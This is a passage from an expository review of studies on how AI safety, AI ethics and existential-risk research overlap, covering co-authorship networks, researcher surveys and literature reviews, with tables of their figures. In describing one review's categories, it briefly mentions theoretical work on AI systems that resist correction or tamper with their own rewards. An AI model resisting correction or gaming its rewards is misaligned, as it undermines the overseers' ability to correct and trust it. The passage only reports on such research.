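Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels among authors while leaving the network unchanged. This removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so it makes the real network look more divided by comparison. Shuffling the labels of papers, and then working out the authors' labels again, would be a fairer test. Even so, some of their other results differ only slightly from the shuffled network:

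| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The best-connected 1% of researchers, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of the paths between the fields, where a path is a chain of co-authors linked by shared papers. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But the same people would be on 52.9% of the paths if the field labels were assigned at random. Most co-authorship networks have a few very well-connected people, and most paths between any two groups run through them.

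They also found that, after removing the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% no longer carried any paths between the fields. They call these connections extremely fragile, but the same thing happened with shuffled labels.

The third row is better evidence of a divide, since about a fifth fewer cross-field pairs are connected than in the shuffled network. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers. Within seven steps, cross-field pairs differ from the average for same-field pairs by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Safety and ethics are probably somewhat separate, but "deeply insular" is too strong.

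The study is also only indirectly relevant to existential risk. Only one of the eight groups of phrases in its safety list is about catastrophe and extinction. The others include ordinary technical subjects, such as making models robust or explaining their decisions, and most of the safety papers are probably about these. Safety and ethics are also not academic disciplines. The study counts two computer scientists who work together as crossing the divide if one studies bias and the other studies attacks on chatbots, but not a philosopher and an engineer who write together about the control of advanced AI.

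A survey of researchers comes closer to measuring collaboration between disciplines. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. By main research area, 32 of the 93 were technical, 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral or philosophical questions. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments.

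Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference that brings together safety and ethics researchers from several disciplines. Its attendees are probably more open to other fields than their colleagues are, so the average technical researcher may collaborate across disciplines even less than the survey suggests. Unwillingness only partly explains the lack of collaboration. Respondents most often blamed the shortage of research with people on a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions.

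The survey covers AI safety and ethics in general, and nobody seems to have checked the disciplines of people who write about AI as an existential risk. Jehn and colleagues found that a wide range of people write the papers in their AI cluster, but the result would be the same if those people were all computer scientists at different universities.

### What the arguments draw on

Bareis and colleagues' main criticism is that perspectives from other disciplines on infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies were "scarce" in the 81 papers they reviewed. Authors commonly compared machines with humans, estimated when AI would surpass people and calculated the probability of disaster. Almost none discussed what such an AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. The reviewers compare this to studying AI inside a closed theoretical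 world.

They mention a few exceptions. David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence by pointing to limits on chip manufacturing and falling research productivity. Beth Singler (2019) examines how stories of an AI apocalypse affect the way people see themselves. Dominic Leggett (2021) compares an AI beyond human control to corporate capitalism, which already steers people's behaviour in pursuit of profit.

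The criticism is plausible, but the review can't show how common the problem is. Bareis and colleagues don't say how many of the 81 papers discuss each subject, so readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what counts as "almost none". Their selection criteria also make it harder to find much social science. They excluded papers that mention extinction only briefly, as a political scientist studying how AI affects relations between nuclear powers might do. The AI cluster in the survey by Jehn and colleagues is defined more loosely and includes work on military uses of AI, government decisions and culture.

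The review acknowledges that critics of the existential-risk argument seem to publish in places that Scopus and Web of Science don't cover. If so, the review understates how much scholars in other disciplines have written about the subject, including work that rejects the argument.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used the same two databases and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They were responding to the view that working on AI safety means worrying about existential risk, which they thought could put off researchers who don't share that worry. On 1 November 2023 they searched for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

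They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning errors or unusual values in data that can cause a model to make mistakes. Other large groups covered systems that are hard to monitor and systems built to the wrong requirements. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on AI systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Only some of the papers in this smallest group were directly about existential risk.

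Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than the existential-risk framing suggests, and that it continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their evidence supports the first conclusion well.

Although the work they describe covers a broad range of risks, most of it is computer science or engineering, and the largest category is new algorithms tested in experiments. Some papers are purely philosophical, on subjects such as human values and responsibility. They recorded authors' affiliations but didn't report how many authors came from each discipline, which would have been more useful for this question than the list of risks.

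The three reviews differ so much because they started from different search terms or selection rules:

| Review | What it selected | Papers | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareis and colleagues | Papers mainly on AI and existential risk | 81 | Many forecasts and philosophical arguments, little social science |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Research on AI that is safe, robust or aligned | 383 | Mostly technical work on present-day systems |
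| *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* | Papers that discuss what "AI risk" means | 81 | Much law, risk research and psychology |

Each choice of search term largely determined the results. "Robust" is a standard statistical term for methods that cope with outliers, so a search for it was bound to find many papers on outliers. A search for "human extinction" was also bound to find speculation about the future, since nobody has data on an extinction caused by AI.

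The results of the two database searches are therefore compatible. Engineers have done a lot of work on AI safety, and the smaller literature on existential risk could still neglect economics and politics. But most of the engineering papers are about something other than extinction, so they can't show that other disciplines have independently come to share the worry about it. Papers in philosophy and religion journals are better evidence that interest has spread, even though some of their authors reject the worry.

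Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later tested whether AI safety and ethics researchers engage with each other's ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, came from their earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

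A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. It could rate all but 19 of the papers. The results were very lopsided:

| Attitude to the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Mentions it but keeps to a separate agenda | 72 | 2.0% |
| Looks for common ground while acknowledging disagreements | 59 | 1.7% |
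| Tries to discredit it | 32 | 0.9% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengaged" as refusing to deal with the disagreement, but the lowest rating for engagement only means that a paper never mentions the other field. There is no particular reason for a paper on a new way to detect faulty data to discuss the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. The 95.4% therefore shows that few papers are about the relationship between the fields, but not that their authors are hostile to it or unaware of it.

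The study also found that the two fields work on some of the same problems, including a lack of transparency, results that are hard to reproduce and weak governance. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that have already occurred, while safety papers focused more on anticipating risks from more capable systems. Researchers with different concerns can therefore work on the same problem without citing each other.

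This can cause practical problems. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI. Researchers in that field developed ways for systems to explain their decisions, assuming this would help people use them well. Later experiments showed that explanations could lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. Psychologists might have caught the problem earlier, and Bo and colleagues worry that AI safety researchers are repeating the mistake on a larger scale.
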